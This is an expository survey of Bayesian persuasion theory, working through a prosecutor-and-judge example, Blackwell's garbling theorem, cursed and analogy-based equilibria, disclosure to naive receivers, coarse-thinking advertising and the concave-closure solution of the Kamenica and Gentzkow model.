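# Bayesian persuasion with coarse, naive and misspecified receivers

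## Senders, receivers and wrong models of the world

Bayesian persuasion is the study of how one person can change what another does by choosing what the other learns. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the subject its name and its standard model, which other economists have since applied to school grades, bank stress tests, police patrols and route-finding software. The persuader in these models decides which facts come to light and how precisely, but he pays nobody and cannot falsify anything.

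In Bayesian persuasion, "Bayesian" describes the receiver, who draws exactly the conclusions that the evidence supports. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) cites ample evidence that people regularly fail to do this. A growing literature therefore studies persuasion when the receiver makes such errors, for example by starting from the wrong odds or counting the same evidence twice. It examines which facts a self-interested persuader would release, how much he would gain, and whether the receiver would be better off hearing nothing.

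### A prosecutor, a judge and Bayes' rule

Economists call the persuader the *sender* and the person he wants to persuade the *receiver*. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The *state* is the fact the receiver cares about but does not know, here whether the defendant is guilty. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each state before she sees evidence. The judge and the prosecutor both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The judge must convict or acquit. She gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence (with a tie, she convicts by assumption). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty.

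Evidence reaches the judge through a *signal*, a rule that fixes the probability of each possible message in each state. Take a forensic test that comes back positive for 60 percent of guilty defendants and for 10 percent of innocent ones. The judge's *posterior* is the probability she gives to guilt once she has seen the result, and Bayes' rule supplies it: multiply the prior by the probability of the message if the defendant is guilty, then divide by the overall probability of the message. After a positive result,

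(0.3 × 0.6) ÷ (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72.

Counting defendants gives the same answer. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, of whom 18 test positive, and 70 are innocent, of whom 7 test positive. So 18 of the 25 who test positive are guilty, a posterior of 0.72. Of the 75 who test negative, 12 are guilty, a posterior of 0.16. The two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior of 0.3, a property that Kamenica and Gentzkow call Bayes-plausibility.

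### Talk, disclosure and commitment

How much the judge can learn from the prosecutor depends on what he is able to do with the facts.

In *cheap talk* the sender already knows the state and can say anything about it without penalty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender whose interests only partly match the receiver's, when the state is a number on a scale. In equilibrium, where neither party can gain by changing behaviour alone, the sender reports only which range of the scale contains the number. The receiver does better as the two parties' interests move closer together. The prosecutor and the judge are an extreme example. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, so he would make any statement that could secure one, and a judge who understands this learns nothing from what he says.

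In *verifiable disclosure*, by contrast, the sender can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller who labels boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the buyer knows that the seller knows how many are inside. If the label promises at least six apples, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he does best to print the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly proved that a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data will, in equilibrium, conceal nothing that bears on the purchase. The proof requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman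 is withholding something.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume *commitment*. The sender chooses the signal before anyone knows the state, the receiver sees which signal he chose, and he cannot alter the signal or hide its result afterwards. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, defends the assumption case by case. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the US Supreme Court held that a prosecutor who withholds evidence favourable to the accused violates due process, and prosecutors already have reason to share unfavourable evidence. A school's grading policy is public, so employers know how grades relate to ability. Kamenica also reports that outcomes are identical to those under commitment in a game where the sender publicly chooses how much he will privately find out and then decides which verifiable facts to reveal. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, commitment lets a prosecutor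 who chooses the investigation well get convictions in 60 percent of cases, even though the judge knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

With cheap talk or disclosure, the receiver has to work out why the sender spoke or kept quiet. Under commitment, she knows how the messages arise, so she needs only a correct prior and Bayes' rule, and she can ignore the sender's motives as long as she believes he is committed.

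### Why free information cannot hurt a correct updater

Without the forensic test, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100. With it, she convicts the 25 who test positive, 18 of them rightly, and acquits the other 75, 63 of them rightly, so she is right 81 times in 100. A much weaker test, whose positive result left her posterior probability of guilt below 0.5, would have changed no verdict, and she would still have been right 70 times in 100.

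A signal cannot lower a Bayesian receiver's expected payoff because, as *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) explains, she can always ignore it and take the action she would have taken anyway. The gain can also be shown geometrically. Let U(μ) be the best expected payoff available at belief μ. For the judge, U(μ) is the larger of μ (convict) and 1 − μ (acquit), which plots as a V with its lowest point at 0.5. In any decision problem, each action's expected payoff is a straight line in the belief, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex. The average of a convex function's values at several points is at least its value at the average point. The posteriors average to the prior, so the average of U over the posteriors is at least U at the prior. For the judge, that average is 0.25 × 0.72 + 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.81, against 0.70 at the prior.

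The statistician David Blackwell extended the comparison from "some information or none" to any two signals. Call signal σ′ a *garbling* of signal σ if someone could produce the messages of σ′ by taking those of σ and scrambling them, without looking at the state. Formally, there must be probabilities γ(s′ | s) of replacing message s by message s′ such that, for every state ω and every message s′,

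σ′(s′ | ω) = Σₛ γ(s′ | s) σ(s | ω).

Blackwell's theorem is that σ′ is a garbling of σ exactly when every decision-maker, whatever her prior and payoffs, does at least as well with σ as with σ′. An empty signal is a garbling of every signal, so the result about free information is a special case. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) illustrates garbling with a report that is right three times in four. Seeing one such report is equivalent to seeing two independent ones and forgetting the second, so two reports are at least as good as one for any decision. For many pairs of signals, neither is a garbling of the other, and which one is better depends on the decision.

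*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proves in general that garbling lowers value, but proves the converse only for two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proves the full equivalence without limiting the number of outcomes.

All of this assumes that the receiver forms her posteriors from the true prior and the true signal. She can ignore evidence, but that protects her only if she can tell when she should. A judge who misreads a test may reach worse verdicts than she would have without it.

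### What a receiver can get wrong

A receiver's *model* is everything she uses to get from a message to a belief. She is *misspecified* if her model is wrong and she does not know it. A judge who is unsure whether the test flags 10 or 20 percent of innocent people, and gives weight to both, still has a sound model with an unknown in it. The formal definition in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) is, roughly, that a model is misspecified when the truth is not among the possibilities the person considers. In that framework, experience leads her to believe whichever of those possibilities is closest to the truth, so she never reaches the truth itself.

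Five parts of the model can fail. The table shows one failure of each, for a judge who has just seen a positive result from the same forensic test.

| What is wrong | Example | Her belief in guilt | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior | She thinks that one defendant in ten is guilty, when the true figure is three in ten. | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| The distribution of messages in each state | She thinks that the test never flags an innocent person. | 1.00 | 0.72 |
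| The relation between messages | She receives the same result in two reports and takes them for two independent tests. | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| The sender's strategy | The prosecutor repeats the test up to six times and shows her only a positive; she thinks he ran it once. | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| The updating rule | She ignores the prior and goes by the test alone. | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The fourth row assumes that errors are independent across runs. Two of these mistakes change the verdict immediately. The judge with the wrong prior acquits when she should convict, and the judge who misjudges the prosecutor's strategy convicts when she should acquit. The others would matter as soon as evidence arrived on the other side. For instance, no later alibi will change the mind of a judge who is certain of guilt.

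People can be careful about the facts and still have a wrong model of the signal. In an exercise by Liang, Ann and Bob share a prior and see the same reading from an instrument. Ann thinks the reading is the true value plus random noise, while Bob thinks the instrument also adds a fixed amount. They form different beliefs, and at least one of them has a misspecified model. The sender can also cause the mistake, as in *Causal Persuasion* (2026), where he can attach an incorrect causal model to accurate data.

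Receivers' mistakes about the sender's strategy can also hurt him. In *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025), the sender has committed to a signal, but receivers doubt this and may switch to a wrong model in which his messages carry no information. He is strictly worse off if they switch.

The judge who ignores the prior breaks Bayes' rule, whereas the other four judges apply it correctly to wrong inputs. Theorists usually study a milder version of her error. For example, *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses David Grether's rule, which raises the prior to a power between 0 and 1, weakening it without removing it. *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification* (Bohren and Hauser, 2024) derives the exact conditions under which a faulty updating rule, together with the person's forecast of her own future beliefs, is equivalent to a wrong model of how signals arise.

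The example shows why conditions are needed. The judge who ignores the prior moves to 0.86 after a positive result and to 0.31 after a negative one, both above 0.3. If a judge starts at 0.3, expects one of these two results and applies Bayes' rule, the two results cannot both make her more convinced of guilt, because her posteriors must average to 0.3 when weighted by the probabilities she assigns to the results. So misjudging the test alone could not produce the first judge's beliefs, but a wrong prior of 0.5 would produce them exactly.

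### Coarse, naive, or merely short of information

Two kinds of misspecified receiver are common. A *coarse* receiver treats different situations, messages or beliefs as if they were the same. A *naive* receiver ignores a relation that matters, such as the reason why someone sent a message or the fact that two reports share a source. The judges who trust the duplicated report and the selected positive are naive. The judge with the wrong prior is neither coarse nor naive, because she is only mistaken about a number. Some receivers are both. For example, a buyer who assumes that an unlabelled box of apples is average is naive because she ignores the seller's reason for leaving the label off, and coarse because she treats silent sellers the same as all the others.

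Coarseness differs from a lack of information because a coarse receiver can see a relevant detail and still ignore it. Suppose two laboratories each return a positive result for 60 percent of guilty defendants, but the careful one also does so for 10 percent of innocent defendants and the careless one for 30 percent. After a positive result, the judge's probability of guilt should be 0.72 if the careful laboratory ran the test and 0.46 if the careless one did. A coarse judge reads the laboratory's name on the report but treats both as "the lab", with a false positive rate of 20 percent, their average across all courts. Her probability of guilt is therefore 0.56 after any positive result, and she convicts. A prosecutor who knows this sends every sample to the careless laboratory and wins 39 convictions per 100 defendants, 21 of them of innocent people.

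Suppose instead that the report form has no space for the laboratory's name, which limits the messages the judge can receive. She has less information than the coarse judge had, but if her model is correct, she infers that a prosecutor would pick the careless laboratory, and she acquits. Milgrom analysed a buyer in a similar position, who can take in only a fixed number of facts about a product. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly infers that the facts he left out are no more favourable than the weakest one he reported. In the standard persuasion problem, a limit on the number of messages often makes no difference. Kamenica notes that the sender never needs more messages than there are actions or states, whichever number is smaller, so two are enough for a judge who can only convict or acquit.

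Costly attention is another case. The laboratory's name may be somewhere in a file that takes an hour to read. Economists usually assume that such a receiver weighs the expected improvement in her decision against the time and effort of reading, so she may reasonably leave the file closed. She knows that she has not read it, so she reasons about the prosecutor's choice just as the judge with the short form does. Putting the name on the first page would help her, but not the coarse judge, who has already read the name and sees no use for it.

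## Communication with coarse and naive players, from 2005

The usual solution for games with private information is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every player knows how each other player's action depends on what that player knows. This rules out, for example, a judge who treats two different laboratories as "the lab". In 2005 two articles relaxed the requirement that players have this knowledge, each in a different way. Over the next few years economists used these weaker requirements, and some simpler ones, to study advertising, disclosure and talk. The senders in these studies already have their information when the game begins.

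### Underrating the reasons behind an action

In laboratory auctions for a prize that has the same value for everyone, winners often pay more than it is worth. Each bidder has a private estimate of the value, and the winner tends to be someone whose estimate was too high. In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) attribute this "winner's curse" to a general mistake in which people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information.

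The size of the mistake is a number χ between 0 and 1. A χ-cursed player thinks that with probability χ the others follow their average behaviour whatever they know, and that with probability 1 − χ they behave as they really do. At χ = 0 the result is Bayesian Nash equilibrium. At χ = 1 the player is "fully cursed" and sees no connection between the others' actions and their information.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate cursedness with a used car priced at $1,000. Half of such cars are lemons, worth nothing to anyone, and the other half are worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which kind he has, so he agrees to sell only if it is a lemon, and a buyer who understands this refuses. A χ-cursed buyer thinks that a car on offer is good with probability χ/2 and therefore worth $1,500χ on average. If χ is above 2/3, she buys a worthless car.

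Bayes' rule turns her mistaken view of the others into a belief. Let p(t) be the prior probability that another player has information t, σ(a | t) the probability that he then takes action a, and σ̄(a) the overall frequency of that action. She thinks that a player with information t takes action a with probability χσ̄(a) + (1 − χ)σ(a | t). Multiplying by p(t) and dividing by σ̄(a) gives

belief in t after seeing a = χ × p(t) + (1 − χ) × [p(t)σ(a | t) ÷ σ̄(a)].

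The expression in square brackets is the correct posterior. A cursed player therefore moves only part of the way from her prior to it, and χ is the share of the distance she does not cover. This is conservative updating, but only when she draws inferences from other people's choices, so a cursed judge would still read a forensic test correctly.

Suppose two prosecutors bring cases to a judge, who always knows which prosecutor she is dealing with. Each prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and either presses the case or drops it. The careful prosecutor wants correct verdicts and presses only the cases against guilty defendants. The ambitious one wants convictions and presses every case. For each prosecutor, three defendants in ten are guilty. A judge who understands how each prosecutor behaves convicts whenever the careful one presses a case. She acquits whenever the ambitious one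 does, because he presses every case and so her estimate of the probability of guilt stays at 0.3.

When the careful prosecutor presses a case, a cursed judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.3χ + (1 − χ) = 1 − 0.7χ. With χ = 0.5 that is 0.65, and she still convicts. With χ above 5/7 she acquits everyone. She knows that he presses 30 percent of his cases, but she doesn't see that they are the guilty 30 percent. Her view of the ambitious prosecutor is correct at any χ because his decision does not depend on guilt. Eyster and Rabin prove more generally that an equilibrium in which nobody's action depends on private information remains an equilibrium at every χ.

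Cursedness can also help communication. In a signalling game that Eyster and Rabin analyse, a sender is equally likely to be good or bad and can send a costly signal. Suppose the signal costs the good type 0.2 and the bad type 0.6, and the sender's payoff is the receiver's belief that he is good, minus any cost. If only good senders signalled, a Bayesian receiver would hold a belief of 1 after the signal and 0 without it, so the bad type would gain by signalling too. A cursed receiver's belief would be 1 − χ/2 after the signal and χ/2 without it, a difference of only 1 − χ. For χ between 0.4 and 0.8, this difference covers the good type's cost but does not exceed the bad type's, so only the good type signals. Above 0.8, neither type signals.

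Eyster and Rabin estimated χ from other researchers' experiments. In one set of auctions with four or more bidders, the estimates were between about 0.4 and 0.9. With three bidders they were above 1, which the theory does not allow, so something besides cursedness was making people overbid. Eyster and Rabin note that bidders in such auctions also overbid when each knows exactly what the prize is worth to him.

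### Knowing only average behaviour

Jehiel (2005), in *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium*, starts from a limit on what people can learn. Nobody meets the same situation often enough to find out how others behave in it, so people pool their experience of situations that seem alike. A player in his model sorts the situations in which others act into *analogy classes* and knows only the average behaviour in each class. She assumes that others behave in that average way in every situation in the class, and she chooses her best action on that assumption. The average must also be correct. If P(s) is the probability that play reaches situation s, and σ(s) is the true behaviour there, her expectation for a class A is

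β(A) = Σ P(s)σ(s) ÷ Σ P(s), summing over the situations s in A.

Jehiel and Koessler (2008), in *Revisiting Games of Incomplete Information with Analogy-Based Expectations*, applied the idea to games with private information.

Return to the two prosecutors, and let the ambitious one handle a third of the cases. The judge now reads court statistics that do not separate the two. She learns, correctly, that prosecutors press every case against a guilty defendant and a third of the cases against innocent ones. After any pressed case, her probability of guilt is

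0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 1/3) = 0.56,

and she convicts. Of 300 defendants, the careful prosecutor handles 200 and wins 60 convictions, all of guilty people. The ambitious one handles 100 and convicts them all, 70 of them wrongly. Neither prosecutor has a reason to change, and the judge's statistics are accurate, so she will find nothing in them to correct her.

The ambitious prosecutor benefits from being rare. If he handled one case in ten, the judge's belief would be 0.81. If he handled more than 3/7 of them, the belief would fall below 0.5, and she would acquit everyone, including the careful prosecutor's guilty defendants. The formula has this property in general, because a player's expectations in rare situations come mostly from common ones.

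The judge makes the opposite mistake if she distinguishes between the prosecutors but pools guilty and innocent defendants. She then knows only that the careful prosecutor presses 30 percent of his cases and the ambitious one presses all of them. She is therefore the fully cursed judge, too sceptical of the careful prosecutor and right about the ambitious one. Eyster and Rabin noted this overlap between the theories. Miettinen (2009), in *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium*, showed that partially cursed equilibria also correspond to particular analogy-based ones.

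Cursed equilibrium requires the modeller to choose only one number, while analogy-based predictions depend on which classes the modeller chooses. Eyster and Rabin did not consider this dependence a strong criticism, because economists choose assumptions about information and payoffs all the time. They criticized their own concept, cursed equilibrium, more strongly. A cursed player underestimates how an opponent's move depends on the opponent's private information, but fully understands how it depends on an earlier move that the opponent saw and the cursed player did not. Rewriting the same game in another form can therefore change the prediction. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends cursed equilibrium to games with several stages.

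The origin of the classes is still an open question. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, suggests that newcomers may receive only coarse statistics, that some features of a situation may be more salient than others, or that people may simplify to learn faster. Almost all applications so far take the classes as given.

### Why some senders stay silent

Grossman and Milgrom's result that sellers disclose everything depends on every buyer taking silence as bad news. Suppose quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller wants buyers' average estimate of it to be as high as possible. A share χ of buyers take silence to mean average quality, 0.5, and the rest interpret it correctly.

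If every sender with quality below some cutoff c stays silent, the sophisticated receivers estimate a silent sender's quality at c/2. The average estimate after silence is then χ/2 + (1 − χ)c/2. A sender exactly at the cutoff must do equally well by proving his quality and by saying nothing, so

c = χ/2 + (1 − χ)c/2, which gives c = χ/(1 + χ).

When a quarter of receivers are naive (χ = 0.25), senders with quality below 0.2 stay silent. Their average quality is 0.1, as sophisticated receivers believe, while naive receivers believe it is 0.5. The average estimate across all receivers is 0.2, so silence slightly helps a sender with quality 0.19 but would hurt one with quality 0.21. If every receiver is naive, the lower half of senders stays silent. Full disclosure occurs only when χ = 0.

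Naive receivers bear most of the loss. If a receiver's loss is the square of her error, the expected loss in the example where a quarter of receivers are naive is about 0.033 for a naive receiver and 0.0007 for a sophisticated one. The sophisticated receiver still loses a little because she can no longer tell silent senders apart.

Eyster and Rabin derive the same cutoff in a mirror-image game about politicians who will not lie but may refuse to answer. In their version every voter is χ-cursed. A sender who cares only about the average response behaves the same way whether a quarter of his audience is completely naive or everyone in it is cursed with χ = 1/4. Eyster and Rabin's original definition of cursed equilibrium does not strictly cover such games, because it requires every type of a player to have the same available actions, and a sender cannot prove a quality he does not have. They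 therefore had to add an assumption about what cursed voters believe after a proof. Laboratory tests of silence broadly support the prediction.

A sender who is free to be vague has another way to exploit naive receivers. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann predict that he will disclose a range that starts at his true quality and extends upward. On a scale from 0 to 1, a sender with quality 0.3 might prove only that it is "at least 0.3". Sophisticated receivers conclude that it is 0.3, but a naive one who takes the middle of the range estimates 0.65.

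### Associations carried from one situation to another

Advertisers often announce irrelevant facts instead of hiding relevant ones. Alberto Culver sold a shampoo with the slogan "We put silk in the bottle". The shampoo did contain some silk, but a company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2008), in *Coarse Thinking and Persuasion*, explain why this might work. People group situations into categories and interpret a message the same way throughout a category. "Silky" is good news about hair, so a consumer who puts shampoo in the same category as hair takes "silk" as good news about shampoo.

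Let situation 0 be judging a shampoo and situation 1 judging hair, and let C be the category that contains both. The coarse thinker's estimate of quality q after message m is a weighted average of the two correct estimates:

p(0 | C) × E[q | m, 0] + p(1 | C) × E[q | m, 1].

The weights are each situation's share of the category. Suppose that silky hair has a quality of 1 and other hair −1, that silk tells a buyer nothing about shampoo, and that hair makes up 60 percent of the category. Then the word "silk" raises the buyer's estimate of the shampoo's quality from −0.6 to 0.6, and the seller would pay up to 1.2 to use it, whereas he would pay nothing if consumers were Bayesian. Mullainathan and colleagues call this effect *transference*. It is weaker for products that people think about a great deal, because those products take up more of their own category. This fits the advice in marketing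 textbooks to give facts when advertising products that buyers care about and to rely on associations for the rest.

A message can also change which category people use, which is called *framing*. The car rental company Avis told customers for about forty years, "We are number two. We try harder." Customers already knew that Avis was smaller than Hertz, but the slogan encouraged them to think of it as an underdog instead of a loser, so the same fact counted in its favour. Since 2019, economists have studied more generally how senders supply interpretations of evidence.

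Framing gives a sender a reason to withhold good news. Mullainathan and colleagues assume that a mutual fund's past returns are uninformative about its quality, but that investors who see returns in an advertisement think of the fund as an opportunity to grab, while investors who see none think of it as a professional adviser. When the market has risen, the fund does best to show its returns, even poor ones. When the market has fallen, it does best to leave them out, even if they are good, because investors don't want an opportunity in a falling market. In an earlier version of the article, Mullainathan and colleagues stress that persuaders can drop informative messages without the audience assuming the worst, contrary to Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning.

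These consumers need not be credulous. Mullainathan and colleagues prove that it makes no difference whether the audience takes messages at face value or understands the persuader's strategy. A shopper may know that the company added silk only for the slogan. Because silk does not affect how well shampoo works, that knowledge does not change her estimate of the product, but the association between silk and hair still does.

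Shoppers might merely be unsure whether silk helps, and a model of an audience that does not know which situation it is in would produce nearly the same mathematics as transference. The best evidence against this explanation is an experiment by Carpenter, Glazer and Nakamoto, whose participants preferred down jackets with "alpine class fill" even after the experimenters told them the attribute was irrelevant. Wine prices are weaker evidence. In May 2007 online merchants charged an average of $12.60 for a large package of one maker's "California Burgundy", which contains none of the Burgundy region's pinot noir grape, and $11.87 for the same maker's "Delicious Red", but the two wines may differ in other ways, as Mullainathan and colleagues acknowledge.

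### Talking to credulous receivers

A cursed receiver infers too little from other players' actions, whereas a credulous receiver believes their messages too readily. Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk does not cover credulous receivers, because its receiver allows for the sender's bias, so he can never systematically deceive her.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study a stock analyst who addresses a market in which a share α of investors believe every word. The true state is x, investors want to take an action equal to x, and the analyst wants their average action to be x + b, where b is his bias. In equilibrium he inflates his report by a fixed amount, and strategic investors subtract it and learn x exactly. Credulous investors act on the report m itself. The average action is therefore (1 − α)x + αm, which equals the analyst's ideal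 when

m = x + b/α.

An analyst with a bias of 1 wants investors to act on 11 on average when the true value is 10. If a quarter of investors are credulous, he reports 14. Credulous investors act on 14 and the others on 10, so the average is 11. If only a tenth are credulous, he has to report 20 to get the same average, so he deceives each credulous investor more when there are fewer of them.

The analyst reveals the whole truth to strategic investors, which he would never do if all investors were strategic. Exaggerating does him no harm when everyone discounts it, but once some investors act on it, too high a report pushes the average action past his own target. A direct penalty for lying would restrain him in a similar way.

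Kartik and colleagues conclude that a legal separation of research from investment banking may be needed to protect credulous investors. If all investors saw through an analyst's bias, the bias would only make the analyst's reports less informative, and the bank would have its own reasons to separate the two businesses. When some investors are credulous, the bank may prefer to keep the conflict of interest.

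The analyst must always have room to exaggerate further. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) puts an upper limit on the state and considers one receiver, who is naive with probability α. Up to some cutoff, the sender's report is inflated but reveals the state. Above it, he has no higher numbers left to report and can give only broad ranges. Suppose the state is a score, uniform between 0 and 100, and the sender's bias is 10. The paper's formulas, and Crawford and Sobel's for a receiver who is certain to be strategic, give the following results.

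| Probability that the receiver is naive | What the sender reports | Mean squared error if she is strategic | Mean squared error if she is naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only whether the score is above or below 30 | 308 | – |
| 0.5 | The score plus 20, for scores up to 76; above that, 100 | 12 | 350 |
| 1 | The score plus 10, for scores up to 90; above that, 100 | – | 93 |

Teaching one receiver to be sceptical helps her a great deal, but teaching everyone does harm, because the error rises from 93 when all are naive to 308 when none are. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that educating the audience may reduce the information it gets, whereas reducing the sender's bias increases it. They also find that their equilibrium fits the experimental results better than Crawford and Sobel's. Subjects exaggerate and crowd their messages at the top of the scale, but still convey more information than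 fully strategic players would.

Ottaviani and Squintani show that the game has other equilibria besides the one in the table. When the share of naive receivers is small, the sender may also keep reporting ranges as if everyone were strategic. One reason to doubt this outcome is that it requires strategic receivers to react oddly to unexpected messages, taking an unusually low report as a sign that the state is high. Still, the harm from education is a property of one equilibrium among several.

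### When the sender is the coarse one

A sender can also misjudge how the receiver will respond to his messages. Hagenbach and Koessler (2020), in *Cheap talk with coarse understanding*, apply Jehiel's concept to a sender who understands only some of the messages available to him. For the other messages, he knows the receiver's average response but not her response to each one.

Suppose that a prosecutor must write one of two legal terms on the file and does not know what either means to the judge. He knows only how often she convicts overall, so both terms look equally good to him, and he is willing to use one for guilty defendants and the other for innocent ones. If he does, a judge who knows his habit learns whether the defendant is guilty, even though the prosecutor always wants a conviction. This would be impossible if he knew what the terms meant to her.

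Now suppose a share k of prosecutors understand both terms. They always write the one that leads to conviction, even when the defendant is innocent. The judge cannot tell which kind of prosecutor she faces, so after reading that term she puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7k), and she convicts if k is at most 3/7. At exactly 3/7 she convicts 60 percent of all defendants, the same rate that Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor achieves by designing the investigation. The example is fragile, since a prosecutor who sees no difference between the terms could just as well choose at random.

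Hagenbach and Koessler show that partial understanding can explain both informative messages and lies when the sender's preferences do not depend on the state. It can also help a moderately biased sender convey information. Jehiel and Koessler had found that coarse grouping by the receiver may do the same in Crawford and Sobel's game.

### Nobody chose the signal

The senders in these models cannot choose in advance which test to run or how often it should be wrong. The silent seller knows his quality and the analyst his forecast from the start. Mullainathan and colleagues' persuader receives a signal from nature and decides only whether to replace it with another message.

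The prosecutor facing the judge who ignores laboratory names won his convictions by choosing the careless laboratory. These models leave out that choice of evidence, so they cannot be used to find the most that a sender could gain from a receiver's mistake, or what evidence he would produce to get it. Their senders also lack commitment, so part of what they gain or lose comes from the receiver's guesses about their motives and part from how she reads the evidence. To separate the two, economists first needed a model with commitment.

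## The Kamenica and Gentzkow model, 2011

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender starts with no more information than the receiver and chooses a signal that will inform them both. The state is then drawn from the prior, and a message is drawn with the probabilities that the signal assigns in that state. After both see the message, the receiver takes the action with the highest expected payoff for her given her posterior, breaking ties in the sender's favor. The sender's payoff may depend only on her action, as the prosecutor's does, or on the state as well.

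### The prosecutor's best investigation

The judge starts at 0.3 and convicts at 0.5 or above, so she acquits everyone unless the prosecutor brings evidence. If he investigated so thoroughly that the truth always came out, she would convict the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he can get twice as many convictions from a vaguer investigation. It ends in one of two messages, g (for "guilty") or i (for "innocent"), with these probabilities:

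| Defendant | Probability of g | Probability of i |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns g for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, so a judge who sees g puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 and convicts. It returns i for the other 40, and she acquits them, certain that they are innocent. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions per 100 defendants, even though the judge knows that he designed the investigation to get as many as possible.

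| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The forensic test described earlier | 25 | 7 | 81 |
| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| The prosecutor's best | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The investigation that is best for the prosecutor changes the judge's verdicts, but she is still right 70 times in 100, the same as with no investigation. After i she wants to acquit, and after g she is indifferent, so she would do equally well if she ignored the evidence and acquitted everyone.

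The prosecutor relies only slightly on the judge convicting when she is indifferent. If she acquitted instead, he could flag slightly fewer innocent people, raising the posterior after g to, say, 0.51, and still get 58.8 convictions per 100 defendants.

### Which beliefs a signal can produce

To prove that no investigation beats this one, Kamenica and Gentzkow replace the choice of a signal with a choice of posteriors. Let σ(s | ω) be the probability of message s in state ω, μ₀(ω) the prior and τ(s) the overall probability of s. By Bayes' rule, the posterior after s is μₛ(ω) = σ(s | ω)μ₀(ω) ÷ τ(s). Multiplying by τ(s) and adding over all messages gives

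Σₛ τ(s)μₛ(ω) = Σₛ σ(s | ω)μ₀(ω) = μ₀(ω),

because the probabilities of the messages in any one state add up to 1. So the posteriors always average to the prior, which is Bayes-plausibility.

Nothing else limits them. Take any list of posteriors μₛ, with probabilities τ(s), whose average is the prior, and define a signal by

σ(s | ω) = μₛ(ω)τ(s) ÷ μ₀(ω).

The values σ(s | ω) are valid probabilities because none is negative and, in each state, they sum over s to μ₀(ω) ÷ μ₀(ω) = 1. A receiver who sees s multiplies σ(s | ω) by the prior μ₀(ω) and gets μₛ(ω)τ(s). These products sum to τ(s) over all states, so dividing each by τ(s) gives her the posterior μₛ.

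The prosecutor wants posteriors of 0 and 0.5 with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, which average to 0.3. The formula gives the probability of g as 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 for a guilty defendant and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 for an innocent one, as in the table. He can therefore choose how to spread the judge's beliefs around 0.3 before considering witnesses and laboratory tests.

### The concave closure

Let v(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it. For the prosecutor, v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A signal with two posteriors corresponds to two points on the graph of v, and the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the line that joins them. With more posteriors, the expected payoff is a weighted average of the heights of all the points.

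The sender can induce any Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors, so its expected payoff can be any weighted average of values of v for which the posteriors average to the prior μ₀. The highest such payoff is V(μ₀), where V is the concave closure of v, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. The sender gains from persuasion exactly when V(μ₀) is greater than v(μ₀).

For the prosecutor, V(μ) equals 2μ for μ up to 0.5 and 1 after that. At a prior of 0.3, it is 0.6. At a prior of 0.1 he could get 20 percent of defendants convicted, and at 0.45 he could get 90 percent. From 0.5 on, the judge convicts everyone without evidence, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from persuasion.

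One can also approach V from above. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2024), in *The persuasion duality*, compare the best mixture of points on the graph with the lowest straight line that lies nowhere below it, and prove that the two have the same height at the prior. The line 2μ is never below the prosecutor's v, so under any signal his payoff is at most the average of 2μ, which is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Dworczak and Kolotilin interpret such a line as a set of prices for the states. In this example the price of a guilty defendant is 2 and the price of an innocent one is 0. At least half of any convicted group must be guilty, so each conviction uses at least half a guilty defendant on average, at a price of 1. The 30 guilty defendants in every 100 are worth 60 and can therefore buy at most 60 convictions.

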